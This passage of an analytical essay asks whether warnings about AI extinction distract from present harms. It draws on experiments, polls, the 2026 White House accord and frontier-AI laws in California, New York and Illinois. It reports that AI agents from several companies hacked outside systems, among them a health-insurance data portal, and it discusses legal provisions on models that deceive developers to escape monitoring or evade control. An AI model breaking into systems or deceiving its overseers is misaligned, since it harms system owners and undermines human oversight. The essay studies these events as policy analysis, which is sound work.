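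*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' common claim that talk of extinction brought hype and investment, which then crowded out attention to present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought the investment and the investment made more people worry about extinction. The paper still grants that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract people from present harms.

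### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from the harms AI already causes. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

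Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who had read about existential risk. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
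|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by luck. Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction, but it narrowly failed the corrected test and did not reappear in June's larger sample. A calculation from the published figures shows that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

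People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones but rated the two about equal in impact, which is odd if they took extinction literally. Perhaps many of them read the frightening headlines as science fiction. If so, a threat they found believable might distract them more from immediate harms.

The participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with one free slot in the parliamentary timetable has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes also limited her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present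 ones.

### Newspapers, polls and governments

Talk of extinction reached the press. In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a week later the *Washington Post* described Stanford students as fixated on an AI apocalypse. *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to the editorial, notes that by then the question had come up in the White House and 10 Downing Street. The editorial and the *Post* article fit poorly with the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because it had given their editors an occasion to write about those harms.

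Studies of the wider debate tend to use broad categories. *WHO and artificial intelligence* finds that academic writing and public debate largely repeat "strong" narratives about AI rather than "weak" ones about specific uses. But its strong narratives include both the singularity and any account of AI as a powerful force whose harms need urgent action, a category that would include O'Sullivan's own essay. Testing his charge would require counting articles about future machines and articles about present ones separately, both before and after 2023.

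Polls suggest that many people want limits on superintelligence. In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. In a Gallup survey earlier that year, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Gallup asked about safety and data security together, so fear of superintelligence may explain little of that 80%. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026.

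Agreeing with a pollster takes much less effort than joining a campaign, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public action. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the story relates to their own lives. Concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, O'Sullivan overestimates how much of the public's attention superintelligence takes.

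His better evidence comes from governments. He points out that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its firmest duties on developers of the largest models, and that Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks. He describes the order as if it were still in force, although Trump had revoked it in January 2025, almost eleven months before the essay appeared.

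The revocation provides a rough test of whether concern about future AI had been crowding out attention to present harms. If it had, present harms should have received more attention when that concern went out of favour, as it did. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled with approval that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" in Paris in February 2025. MeriTalk contrasts the declaration from the first international AI summit, held in Britain in 2023, which concentrated on safety and equal access, with the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which stressed voluntary, industry-led measures.

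Concern about AI's present harms seems to have lost influence along with concern about severe risks, as governments sought growth. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he ended its provisions on civil rights and workers as well as its requirements for large models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for AI in areas such as hiring and policing, mainly to reduce the burden on businesses and because technical standards were late. Britain fits O'Sullivan's account better. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it kept the work on severe risks and said the institute would not focus on bias.

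### The statement of 2023 and the accord of 2026

The extinction statement that Hinton and Altman signed in May 2023 mentions only what AI might do in the future. At 22 words, it was short enough for politicians to quote, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September.

UN Secretary-General Guterres's response to the statement was more mixed than his best-known line suggests. While presenting proposals against hatred and lies online, he told governments to take the warnings seriously, but added that AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing. Leading politicians therefore heard this objection within weeks of hearing about extinction. A House of Lords committee later called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned policymakers against distraction, though it did not rule out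 catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the committee and objects that even a debate about immediate harms can miss those in poorer countries, such as Kenya's struggles with organised misinformation.

Three years later, on 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

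- controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord takes its name from Trump's renaming of AI. Its concern with alignment comes from people who had worried about superintelligence for decades. The controls also have to cover biological and chemical threats, which are still mostly predicted. One clause instead responds to recent incidents. It says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, as models from three of the signatories had done. None of the four layers deals with bias, surveillance or working conditions.

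The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that laws may follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies have since agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December.

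### What three states wrote into law

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, does have legal force. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the computing power used in training: more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and all of them must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

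- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law's findings and definitions never mention superintelligence, but the law does cover models evading control, the danger that Good had in mind when he hoped his machine would be docile. The California Assembly's analysis of an early version described the bill as aimed at harm from models so advanced "that they are not yet known to exist". Cyberattacks were already familiar by 2025, and deception by models falls somewhere between the familiar and the hypothetical. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs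 in a test designed to provoke it. Legislators probably added that exception because researchers had already seen models deceive people in tests.

The words "single incident" exclude most of what O'Sullivan writes about. If scheduling software hurt ten thousand warehouse workers one at a time by making them hurry, this law would not count their injuries as a catastrophe, even if a frontier model ran the software.

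New York's lawmakers first went further than California's. Their RAISE Act would have forbidden a developer to release a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and in 2026 lawmakers replaced its text with one much closer to California's law. The new text mainly requires companies to publish their precautions and report incidents, usually within 72 hours. The state will not enforce it until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that lawmakers copied the provision on deceptive models almost word for word from California's law.

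Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that uses similar definitions. It also became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Daily Herald quotes the law's sponsor, Daniel Didech, telling reporters that governments had answered the risks of cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards, without banning them. Although the law is about machines that escape control, his defence of it does not rely on a singularity and is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's story of AI as a normal technology.

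Lawmakers in all three states thus accepted much of the list of dangers that people who predict superintelligence had drawn up. The most worried of those people want to stop or slow the training of more powerful models, but none of the three laws does this.

### Stories or break-ins?

A rival explanation for all this activity is that politicians reacted to events. In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered real outside systems, and nobody needs a theory of superintelligence to be alarmed by that. The order of events helps distinguish between the two explanations.

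| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order on AI and cybersecurity |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts its law |
| Late July to September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclose break-ins |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord |

The disclosures came too late to cause any of the state laws. Some of the break-ins had happened earlier, but legislators did not yet know about them. Predictions, laboratory experiments and the companies' own warnings more likely prompted those laws.

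The June order has a third kind of cause, a measured ability of AI models. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of debate in the administration about how much advanced models could speed up cyberattacks. Anthropic had restricted one of its models in April because it was so good at hacking. Officials acted before they knew of any accident, and they did not have to believe in an intelligence explosion to do so.

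The break-ins explain the accord better than the predictions do. They came just before it, one of its clauses describes them, and Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. They also changed the minds of people whom predictions had not persuaded, including Trump, who had opposed new safety rules for more than a year. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those executives had heard the story of dangerous AI more often than almost anyone, but it had not led them to heed the warnings.

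Still, the story probably affected how people interpreted the break-ins. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. It did far more damage than the AI companies have disclosed from the break-ins, yet no president summoned the industry to sign an accord. One difference is that people had spent decades predicting that AI, unlike antivirus software, would escape human control. Another is that engineers understood CrowdStrike's mistake within hours, whereas the AI incidents kept coming, from several companies. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but someone who had never heard of superintelligence might have blamed the break-ins on badly configured test environments and asked for better firewalls rather than the alignment checks called for in the accord.

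The break-ins also make it harder to argue that fear of future AI distracts from present harms. O'Sullivan contrasts actual suffering with a theoretical machine, but when an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, a small part of what people had feared became a present harm to a government agency.

### Who gained influence and who lost it

The heads of AI companies gained the most visibly. Under the accord, their companies will meet regularly to set standards for the whole field, and under California's law each large developer writes its own safety framework. O'Sullivan predicted something like this when he wrote that executives use warnings to become indispensable. He also expected the story to protect them from regulation, but it has brought them duties that makers of ordinary software don't have. The industry was divided over these duties.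 Anthropic supported SB 53, while trade groups including TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, according to the California Assembly. In Illinois, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI also gained. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. The California Assembly's analysis quotes the letter, and the law that followed protects whistleblowers. Illinois will also create work for outside auditors. People who want development to stop have achieved much less.

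Under the June order, developers can voluntarily give federal security officials a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The public can't see how this works, because the framework is confidential. On 9 September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Disclosure is limited in California too, where the public records law does not cover the incident reports that companies send to the state. Citizens will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

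Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state's act overrides local regulation of AI. If courts read that provision broadly, a city council could no longer set its own rules for facial recognition or for software that screens job applicants. This would be the clearest case of a law about catastrophes limiting protection against present harms, and the provision would have that effect regardless of which harms people were paying attention to.

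The warehouse workers have gained very little, but it is hard to blame that on legislators being distracted by superintelligence. In September 2025 the California legislature passed both SB 53 and SB 7, a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Labour groups had supported SB 53 alongside AI safety groups. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed SB 7, which business groups had opposed. He said its requirements were too broad.
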